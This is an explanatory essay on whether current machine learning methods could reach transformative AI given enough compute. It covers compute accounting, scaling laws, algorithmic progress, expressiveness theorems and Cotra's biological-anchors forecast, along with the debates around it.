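# Is current machine learning general but too inefficient? The dispute and the evidence on algorithmic progress

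## The question and the background it needs

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their abilities from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Large neural networks have dominated the field since the early 2010s. Engineers train them on large datasets and, more recently, then train them further by trial and error. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far these methods can go. Some think the methods could already produce AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that the obstacle is cost. On that view, the remaining research is mostly about making the same methods cheaper. Others think the methods lack something that no affordable amount of computation could make up for.

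People can mean different things by this question, so a concrete version helps. If machine learning methods were frozen as they stood in a particular year, with no better network designs or training recipes allowed, could any amount of computation produce transformative AI, and if so, how much would it take? Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built an influential 2020 forecast around a question of this kind. As summarized by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, her problem is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and then when somebody could afford it.

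How much computation the methods would need matters as much as whether they would suffice. One person might answer "yes, with a thousand times the computation of today's largest training run", and another "yes, with more than all the computers on Earth will ever perform". Both think the methods are sufficient in principle, but they should expect very different things from the next twenty years. The year matters too. Someone could consistently answer no for the methods of 2020 and yes for those of 2026, since researchers added a good deal in between.

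### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers, passes through many layers of multiplication and addition, and comes out as an answer. The parameters start at random, so the first answers are worthless. In Karnofsky's example from *Forecasting transformative AI*, engineers train a network to tell dogs from cats by feeding it a million labelled photographs. After each one, a small change to the parameters makes the right answer more likely on similar photographs.

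The usual procedure for making those changes is gradient descent. It uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each parameter would reduce the error, then moves every parameter a small step in its direction. By repeating this many times, a model can learn to recognize cats without anyone specifying what a cat looks like.

Language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, go through two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and has to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The text supplies the right answer, so no human needs to label anything, and trillions of examples are available. The average error on these predictions is the pre-training loss. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and training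 makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be an automatic check or a model of what human raters prefer. In today's dispute, "current methods" means this combination of large networks, gradient descent on large datasets, and then reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model without changing its pre-training loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Jared Kaplan of the AI company Anthropic compared several models' pre-training loss with their scores on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1. So someone who predicts what "scaling up" will achieve needs to specify which stage of training they would scale.

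Using a trained model is called inference, and the computation this takes is inference compute, which can also be adjusted. OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute per question and accounts for part of its lead over GPT-4o.

### Counting computation

The unit of account is the FLOP, a floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a different quantity. It measures how fast the hardware runs, as a speed differs from a distance.)

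Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* calculates total training compute by starting with the number of operations in one forward pass, from input to output. It adds the backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the model and takes roughly twice as many operations. It then multiplies the sum by the number of examples and by the number of times training runs through them.

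For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, the calculation fits on the back of an envelope:

- The model has about 175 billion parameters, and each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass costs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token.
- With the backward pass, that becomes about 10^12 FLOP per token.
- Training covered about 300 billion tokens, which brings the total to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

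Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rounds this figure to 10^23. Forecasters in this area count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and a factor of three seldom changes anyone's mind. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is at most about 300 times GPT-3's training compute.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it once. GPT-3 needs a single forward pass to produce a token, so by the figures above its training used as much computation as generating about 900 billion tokens. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a medium-sized computer is enough to run GPT-3 but would have taken tens to hundreds of years to train it. A system could therefore need little computation to use and still need far too much for anyone to create, which is why the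 question above is mainly about training compute.

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as training compute grows. To find them, researchers train a series of models of increasing size on increasing amounts of data, then fit a formula that gives the error as a function of those two quantities. Typically, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error. If that fraction were one tenth, for illustration, ten times the compute would leave 90% of the avoidable error, a hundred times would leave 81%, and a thousand times would leave about 73%. Progress of this sort is predictable, but each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

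There is less public evidence about reinforcement learning. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 podcast interview, the host Dwarkesh Patel said that no scaling law for it was publicly known. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that companies had published results on mathematics contests in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

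A scaling law for pre-training predicts how well a model will guess the next token, but it doesn't by itself predict which abilities come with a given error. So someone can accept the scaling laws and still doubt that current methods can reach transformative AI.

### Transformative AI, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's forecast narrowed this to a single trained model that would have at least as profound an impact if many copies of it were run. Karnofsky focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Because these definitions are based on effects, a system could qualify even if it learned quite differently from a person and had odd gaps in its abilities. A critic who argues that current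 methods fall short of transformative AI because they lack some human trait must therefore also show that the trait is necessary for these effects.

Algorithmic progress is usually defined as a reduction in the resources required to reach a given level of performance (Ho 2024, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*). If a new training recipe needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a level that used to take 10^23, it has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. The recipe here includes the data. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suspects that better data accounts for most of the gains, so he finds the word "algorithmic" a bit of a misnomer. He thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, with very wide uncertainty.

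OpenAI described a pattern in this kind of progress, borrowing the terms "tick" and "tock" from the semiconductor industry. A new capability typically takes a lot of compute to achieve the first time, and refinements then make it achievable with much less.

The definition assumes that the old method could have matched the new method's result given enough resources, and the dispute largely depends on that assumption. Calling a new method ten times more efficient means that the old one would have needed ten times the resources to get the same result. If the old method could never have got that result, the ratio is undefined.

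Where the ratio exists, it can be used to calculate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. Suppose a laboratory has four times as much compute as it had in the base year, and its methods have become three times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so it can now train a model that would have taken 12 times its original compute with the original methods. Astral Codex Ten cites estimates from Epoch AI in which compute grows 3.6-fold and efficiency 3.0-fold in a year, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold (the factors are rounded).

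The multiplication works only if the efficiency gain is the same at the old and new budgets. Ho explains that on a chart of capability against compute, such a gain shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. Other improvements, called scale-dependent, do change the slope. For example, a method might save a factor of two in a small training run and a factor of fifty in a large one, so "three times as efficient" would be true at only one scale.

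A forecaster can use effective compute to turn the frozen-methods question into a date. The forecaster estimates how many FLOP the methods of 2020 would need to produce transformative AI, then asks when better methods and bigger budgets will together provide the equivalent of that much compute. This calculation works only if some definite number of FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods.

### Three positions at the end of 2026

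Current AI systems have become very capable. In November 2026, as Zvi noted in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the machine-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued that AI-driven advances in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. He also described current systems as adept at complex cyberattacks. However, the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, as the Anthropic co-founder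 Sam McCandlish summarised it in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Forecasters who have seen this evidence still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Amodei thinks that current methods suffice and sees no need for a new kind of learner. In 2017 he wrote an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he told Patel that he still believes it. According to the hypothesis, the factors that matter are raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly, while clever new techniques don't matter very much. He regards reinforcement learning as a continuation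 of the same approach. He does call for larger scale and broader training as well as greater efficiency, so "only efficiency is missing" slightly oversimplifies his view.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that a new learning algorithm is needed. Amodei nevertheless cites Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a statement of his own hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Patel's paraphrase of the complaint, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-made practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Patel is referring to sample efficiency, the technical term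 for how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience.

Someone can think human-level AI will need a new algorithm without expecting it to arrive late. According to Astral Codex Ten, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to Cotra's forecast. He argued that the builders of human-level AI would probably take "an algorithmically different approach" rather than run her imagined training process faster, yet he expected human-level AI sooner than she did.

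Mark Xu, who joined the argument over Yudkowsky's objection, doubts that the line between a cheaper method and a new one is sharp. In his model, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces, every algorithm improves with more compute within some range, and returns diminish steeply beyond it. A new algorithm may convert compute into performance somewhat more efficiently, but much of its value is that its range extends further. The same invention can look like a modest efficiency gain in a small experiment and a new ability in a large one. Christiano made a related point about chess programs in the same exchange. Two decades of better software mattered much less than better hardware for playing at the standard of 1995, but software looks far more important for playing at the standard of 2015, because the old programs basically cannot reach that level on any amount of hardware.

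## What it means for a learning method to be general in principle

Someone who calls current methods "general" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that networks are expressive enough, meaning that some setting of a network's parameters would produce the behaviour in question. A stronger claim is that training would find such a setting with unlimited computation and data. The strongest is that training would find it with the computation and data the world could supply.

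Multiplying two 20-digit numbers illustrates the difference between three claims about generality. The first is that a network is expressive enough, meaning that some choice of parameters gives the right products. The second is that training would succeed with unlimited resources, since the network could see all 10^40 pairs of numbers and memorize the answers. The third and strongest is that training would succeed on a real budget, where the network might see a few million examples and has to learn a procedure that also works on pairs it has never seen. Forecasters disagree about the third claim, but the best-known theorems about the generality of learning machines concern the first two.

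### What a network can represent

The classic result is the universal approximation theorem. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989 that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. With one input, each unit can produce a steep step from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. Subtracting one step from a slightly earlier one leaves a narrow bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

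The theorem allows a network "as large as necessary", which can mean one too large to build. A network that gives every possible input its own bump is in effect a lookup table. For black-and-white images of 17 by 17 pixels, it would need 2^289 bumps, or about 10^87, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Many useful functions need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones or provide a way to find the parameters.

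Today's language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, in which each layer updates the representation of every token using the tokens before it. Theorists compare it with a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape it can read and write. A system is "Turing complete" if it can imitate every Turing machine. Since a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that any computer can, a Turing complete system can represent any computable behaviour. Pérez and colleagues proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that the transformer is Turing complete with a fixed number of parameters and no external memory. Their proof assumes that the numbers inside the network can have unlimited digits, whereas real models store each number in a few bytes.

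Later work assumes more realistic numerical precision and studies how many intermediate steps the model may write down before it answers. A transformer that must answer immediately passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by a long list of swaps and asks where each cup ended up. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each step is easy because it involves only one swap.

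Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this writing helps. If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can recognize any pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory could check. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their result for a polynomial number of steps, which captures exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits. If a circuit of T logic gates can do a calculation, a transformer of constant depth can do it in T written steps, for any T that is polynomial in the input's length.

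A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The tokens it writes form a log of the machine's state and what is on its tape. To take the next step, the network adds up all the earlier movements along the tape to find the machine's current position, recovers the symbol there, and applies the matching rule.

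So current methods are expressive enough, apart from a technicality. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a real transformer can look back over only a finite stretch of text, so it isn't strictly Turing complete even when it writes out its steps. The same is true of a laptop, because its memory is finite. But expressiveness is too common to be strong evidence of progress. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, were already known to be Turing complete in the 1990s, and nobody takes that as evidence that those networks were close to transformative AI. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that they analysed what transformers can express and left open what they can learn.

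### What unlimited computation would find

Theorists have also described procedures that would learn almost anything if computation were free. The best known is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Given a string of data x, it considers every computer program whose output begins with x, and it gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Adding up these weights gives

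M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next symbol, the procedure compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so a 20-bit program that fits the data counts about a billion times as much as a 50-bit program that fits equally well. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that the total number of errors the method will make on a deterministic sequence is limited, but that the limit doesn't indicate when they will occur.

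Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action. It treats every program as a possible description of its environment, weights the programs by length in the same way, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. If general intelligence means success across every environment that a program could describe, AIXI has a good claim to it. No computer can run AIXI, because calculating the weights would require knowing which of infinitely many programs ever produce the right output, and no algorithm can determine that in general.

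Levin search, devised by Leonid Levin, runs on a real computer and applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the running time, and stops when one produces a correct answer. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin search needs roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. Theorists therefore describe it as being as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor. For a program of 1,000 bits, about a line or two of text, that factor is 2^1000, or about 10^301.

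Go is a more familiar example. Given enough time, a short program could play it perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end, marking each as won or lost, and working backwards, counting a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, lines of play. A computer that had performed 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 operations.

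These procedures would find the right behaviour with unlimited resources, but gradient descent on a large network might not, because it could settle on a mediocre solution and stay there. A defender of current methods can usually still call them general by assuming that the training data contain the right answer for every possible situation. Memorizing the data would then be enough, but a lookup table would also count as a general learning method under that assumption.

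Forecasters do rely on such arguments. In Astral Codex Ten's account, Cotra discusses how computation and understanding can substitute for each other. Somebody with no idea how to build a thinking machine could still, in theory, re-run evolution or use AIXI. All AI research would then consist of finding more efficient ways to do something already possible, and her forecast includes a term for those efficiency gains. The review responds with the example of a Victorian scientist who predicts space travel by extrapolating the growth of ships. The Victorian argues that one could always stand a ship on its end and climb it into space, so engineers are only looking for something more efficient. Rockets would be enormously more efficient than the ladder of ships, but knowing that doesn't help the Victorian predict when anyone will invent one.

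### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s, seem to imply that no learning method can be general. In the simplest version, a learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every learner does exactly as well on the unseen labels as random guessing.

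For example, four inputs that are each labelled 0 or 1 have 16 possible labellings. After a learner sees three of the labels, two labellings remain, one with a 0 for the last input and one with a 1. If both are equally likely, any guess about the last label is right half the time, so the three known labels don't help. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the same assumption with the colour of the sky. If every possible history of sky colours is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

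People often cite the theorem to argue that each domain needs its own specially designed algorithm, which would count against current methods because they apply much the same design to text, images and proteins. This argument depends on treating all conceivable problems as equally likely, and nearly all of those problems consist of random noise. Lattimore and Hutter showed that if simpler problems are more probable, in Solomonoff's sense, some algorithm beats chance, although they call this result extremely weak.

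Goldblum and colleagues went on to test whether real data and real networks have the required simplicity. They measured it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million ones in a row has a very short description, while a million coin tosses need about a million bits. By using trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections, they could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that the labels were random. They then looked for a matching preference in the networks:

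- They rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into artificial images, and trained a small image-recognition network on them. It predicted well, even though the "images" had no spatial structure at all.
- They gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by formulas of varying length. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i yields 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew, and the larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.
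- They found a preference for simple, repetitive strings even in GPT-2 networks with random parameters, before any training.

Wolpert would not regard this as a refutation. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he says that he never advocated treating all problems as equally likely. He uses that assumption as a mathematical device to show that a method's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems the world poses. He argues that replies based on simplicity just assume a particular distribution of problems, and that knowing only that the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use.

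Wolpert's best example is cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Always keeping the worst would work equally well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert can't imagine a scientist preferring to do that, but nobody has formally stated what assumption about the world justifies cross-validation.

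## Estimating how much computation fixed algorithms would need

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. Theorems about what networks can express, or what a learner could do with unlimited resources, don't provide such an estimate. Nobody could run the training to find out, so she looked for reference points in biology, which she called anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs and the computation that went into evolving it. The report is still a draft, over 200 pages long by Epoch AI's count.

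Cotra used "the algorithms of 2020" somewhat loosely. She imagined researchers having two to five years to design a training run, which is enough time to work out the details of a big project but not to wait decades for new ideas. She also assumed they would have whatever data and practice environments they needed.

### From a brain to a number of FLOP

Most of the estimate comes from one formula:

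training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would get in one second, however fast the computer runs. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs. K and α are taken from experiments on existing networks.

H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience a model must go through, on average, before it is possible to determine whether a small change made it better or worse. A language model gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is about a second or less. If a model spent two subjective years writing a novel and was graded only once, at the end, its horizon would be two years. Each data point is one horizon long, so doubling H doubles the computation needed for training.

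The middle case goes as follows:

1. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplies this by ten, since she judged the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. F is then 10^16.
2. In common designs, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per forward pass. A model working at human speed might need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second, given that people speak about 2.5 words per second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and she settles on about 30. Dividing 10^16 by 30 gives P ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and nearly 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 has parameters.
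3. She sets α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. With K at 1,700, the value in one of her worked examples, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6 × 10^14 data points, or about two per parameter.
4. Multiplying F by the number of data points gives 6 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon.

This calculation uses the middle value of each input. Cotra instead drew the inputs from wide probability distributions, and her results centre on roughly 10^30 × H FLOP. With a horizon H of about nine hours (3 × 10^4 seconds), training would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP, 10^11 times as much as GPT-3.

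The estimate is very sensitive to α. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, raising α by 0.1 multiplies the estimate by about 28. Earlier experiments had suggested values of α from 0.37 to 1.39, depending on what the experimenters measured.

### How long the horizon might be

H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered values from one second to several years plausible, and that range alone changes the estimated computation by about eight orders of magnitude.

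Cotra's case for a long horizon begins with sample efficiency. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a human professional needs a few years of practice. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and she doubted that researchers would soon write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. But gradient descent might produce a network that learns quickly, much as natural selection produced brains. Researchers call this meta-learning. Training may have to give two similar networks several months each to practice a skill in order to determine which is better at learning it over that time.

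Cotra largely accepts that gradient descent learns inefficiently, but she treats this as something that enough computation could make up for. A critic might think the inefficiency shows that the whole approach is wrong.

Her example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes it needs a one-hour horizon and a network with 3 × 10^9 parameters, which is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. The formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. On these figures, such a model wouldn't have been worth the money, so it's unsurprising that nobody had built one. The absence of good meta-learning in 2020 was therefore weak evidence that it was impossible.

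Researchers can also shorten the horizon. They can train a model to imitate experts, reward individual steps that they expect to help later, or train it on short pieces of reasoning and chain these together. Long-term skills may also be simpler than short-term ones, and so need fewer examples. For instance, OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. Its strategy over a whole match was mediocre, but it was so good at fast combat that it beat strong human players.

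### The six anchors

Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges, which give three of her six anchors. The other three start from different biological quantities. Each weight in the table is her probability that the anchor describes the least computation that would be enough.

| Anchor | Reference point | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
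| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
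| None of these | More than even the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second over a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She then cut the probability of any requirement that a company could already have met, since a company able to train a transformative model for a few million dollars would probably have done so. That raised the median to 10^28 FLOP and removed about 30% of this anchor's probability.

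Steven Byrnes, a researcher who draws on neuroscience to think about future AI, has argued that the main comparison should be with the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. In his analogy, a lifetime corresponds to one complete training run, and evolution corresponds to the people who choose the learning algorithm and its settings. Those people don't need millions of generations, because they can think about each result and test ideas at small scale. Byrnes guesses, without much confidence, that they would need 10 to 100 full runs, or 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in total. But he also thinks the brain's learning algorithms are of a different type from today's deep learning. If so, his estimate applies to an algorithm that nobody has written, and the 2020 methods might need far more.

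The genome anchor relies on the fact that evolution searched over compact genomes, not over every possible arrangement of synapses. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, so Cotra used that number as P and kept a horizon of years. She was sceptical of this anchor because researchers didn't know how to build a network with so few parameters and so much computation. The video-game example also counts against it. If the size of the genome determined the cost of meta-learning, that model would have cost only a little over $2 million, and somebody should have trained it by 2020.

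For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or about 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons evolved.

Cotra thought it 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. Her main reason was that machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognizing objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. Training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Researchers could also use smaller populations than nature did and select more directly for the abilities they wanted. She could see a case for raising the chance that this much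 computation would not be enough from 10% to 25%, but not to 50% or more.

The comparison with AlphaStar shows that evolution used far more computation than necessary to produce some abilities, but not that gradient descent can produce all of evolution's abilities with less. Cotra acknowledged that gradient descent might get stuck in one of an astronomical number of bad solutions before reaching a transformative one, but she saw no strong reason to expect this. Her 90% is a judgment about training runs vastly larger than any yet tried.

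### Savings and breakthroughs

All these figures are for 2020 algorithms. To estimate the requirement for a later year, Cotra had to allow for algorithmic progress, which can come in two forms.

The first is a steady reduction in the computation required, which moves the whole distribution down. She assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years until it had fallen by between one and five orders of magnitude in total. That is slower than the halving every 16 months that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured for image recognition. If the 2020 requirement were 3 × 10^34 FLOP and it fell by a factor of 1,000, the new requirement would be 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

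The second is a breakthrough that makes an impossible requirement feasible. If gradient descent would get stuck however large the network, the computation required would be infinite, and halving it every two years would leave it infinite. A new training method that didn't get stuck would reduce the requirement to a feasible amount, but we couldn't have predicted when from any trend in past savings.

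Cotra's model handles the first form much better than the second. For the 10% of cases in which no anchor works, she assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century, and called the assumption somewhat conservative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who otherwise admired the model, thought it made progress too slow even in the remaining cases. He considered a halving every two and a half years about right for normal incremental work, but thought very important ideas appear about once a decade and should raise the average rate of progress. He found it hard to believe that the AI of 2040 would still consist of big networks trained by gradient descent.

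### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo also devised a thought experiment in 2021 that makes the disagreement easier to see. He imagined that in 2016 all computers suddenly became a trillion (10^12) times faster, while everyone's ideas about AI stayed the same. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so DeepMind and OpenAI could have used about 10^35 on each instead. He asked whether anybody would then have built transformative AI by the end of 2020.

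He then described projects they might have tried. One, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar with a network the size of a human brain. It trains on thousands of different games and also learns to predict text and video from the internet. In another, Skunkworks, computers design machines and test them in enormous numbers of detailed physical simulations. These projects use brute force on a scale nobody could afford, but they need few ideas that people didn't have in 2020.

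In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an attack on Cotra's method, Kokotajlo said that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. He asked anyone who disagreed what would stop OmegaStar, Skunkworks and all their obvious variants from being transformative. By his account, Cotra put the chance that it would be enough at about 50%. That fits her table, where the anchors with medians below 10^35 have a combined weight of 65%, though each leaves some chance that the true figure is higher.

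The thought experiment replaces a vague question about generality with the probability that 10^35 FLOP would have worked. Someone who thinks it almost certainly would have should regard current methods as general but inefficient, while expecting almost certain failure means believing that a trillionfold increase in computation couldn't make up for the missing ideas.

Kokotajlo's scenario doesn't completely separate computation from ideas, though. Carl Shulman, who has written extensively on AI forecasting, pointed out in the same discussion that more computation also lets researchers run more experiments and makes different algorithms attractive. With computers a trillion times faster, a student could have repeated all the deep learning research of the 2010s on a laptop. Some of the success in Kokotajlo's scenario might therefore come from better algorithms that people discovered along the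 way. Faster computers also wouldn't have supplied the real-world feedback that some tasks would need.

### Whether the quantity means anything

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, questioned whether there is a quantity to estimate. Cotra's defenders spoke of the number of "2020 FLOP" that transformative AI needs. Kosoy replied that building it with 2020 algorithms might be impossible without a truly astronomical amount of computation. Converting computation between years has the same problem. If the 2020 algorithms stop improving with more computation at some point, no reasonable amount of 2020 computation is equivalent to a run with the algorithms of 2035.

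One of her historical tests was whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method behind classic chess programs, could match DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo if it had some "not-crazy" advantage in computation. Another was whether chatbots in the style of Eliza, a 1960s program that turned a user's phrases into stock replies, could at any scale compete with GPT-3.

Mark Xu answered this with a model in which each algorithm has a limited range. He argued that researchers replace exhausted algorithms at a fairly regular rate, so forecasters can still draw a trend in performance per FLOP. Kosoy found this regularity suspicious and asked why one smooth relationship should hold across very different algorithms. Even if it did, she couldn't see how it would justify the three anchors that assume a brain-sized network. Those anchors extend the data requirements of 2020 networks to a network nearly 2,000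 times the size of GPT-3. On Xu's own model, networks of the 2020 kind might hit steeply diminishing returns long before they reached that size.

Kokotajlo answered that Kosoy was combining three questions: what the quantity means, whether 2020 algorithms could succeed without an astronomical budget, and why anyone should trust the comparison with a brain-sized network. He thought Cotra's definitions and his own thought experiment dealt with the first. He gave his figure of 10^35 in answer to the second, and mostly agreed with Kosoy on the third. He wouldn't put much weight on those anchors, and said people could use the framework without them by entering their own probabilities for each order of magnitude.

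He seems right that the smallest amount of computation with which a project could succeed using 2020 methods is a definite quantity, even if nobody can measure it and even if it is infinite. But that is no reason to believe any particular number. Without the brain-sized networks, which carry 65% of Cotra's weight, a forecaster has to rely mostly on intuitions about what projects like OmegaStar could do. The resulting estimate organizes opinions about the requirement but rests on much less independent evidence than the formula suggests.

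### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky argued that the computation needed to build AI depends on how much the builders know. They might need a computer far beyond anything on Earth if they understand almost nothing about intelligence, but only a modest one if they understand enough. We can't use facts about the brain to predict how much computation people will need in 2035, because those facts don't show how much people will know by then.

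Yudkowsky compared the method to forecasting AI from power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers clearly use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation in equally different ways, and that people overlook this because they know less about how brains compute than about how bodies turn food into energy.

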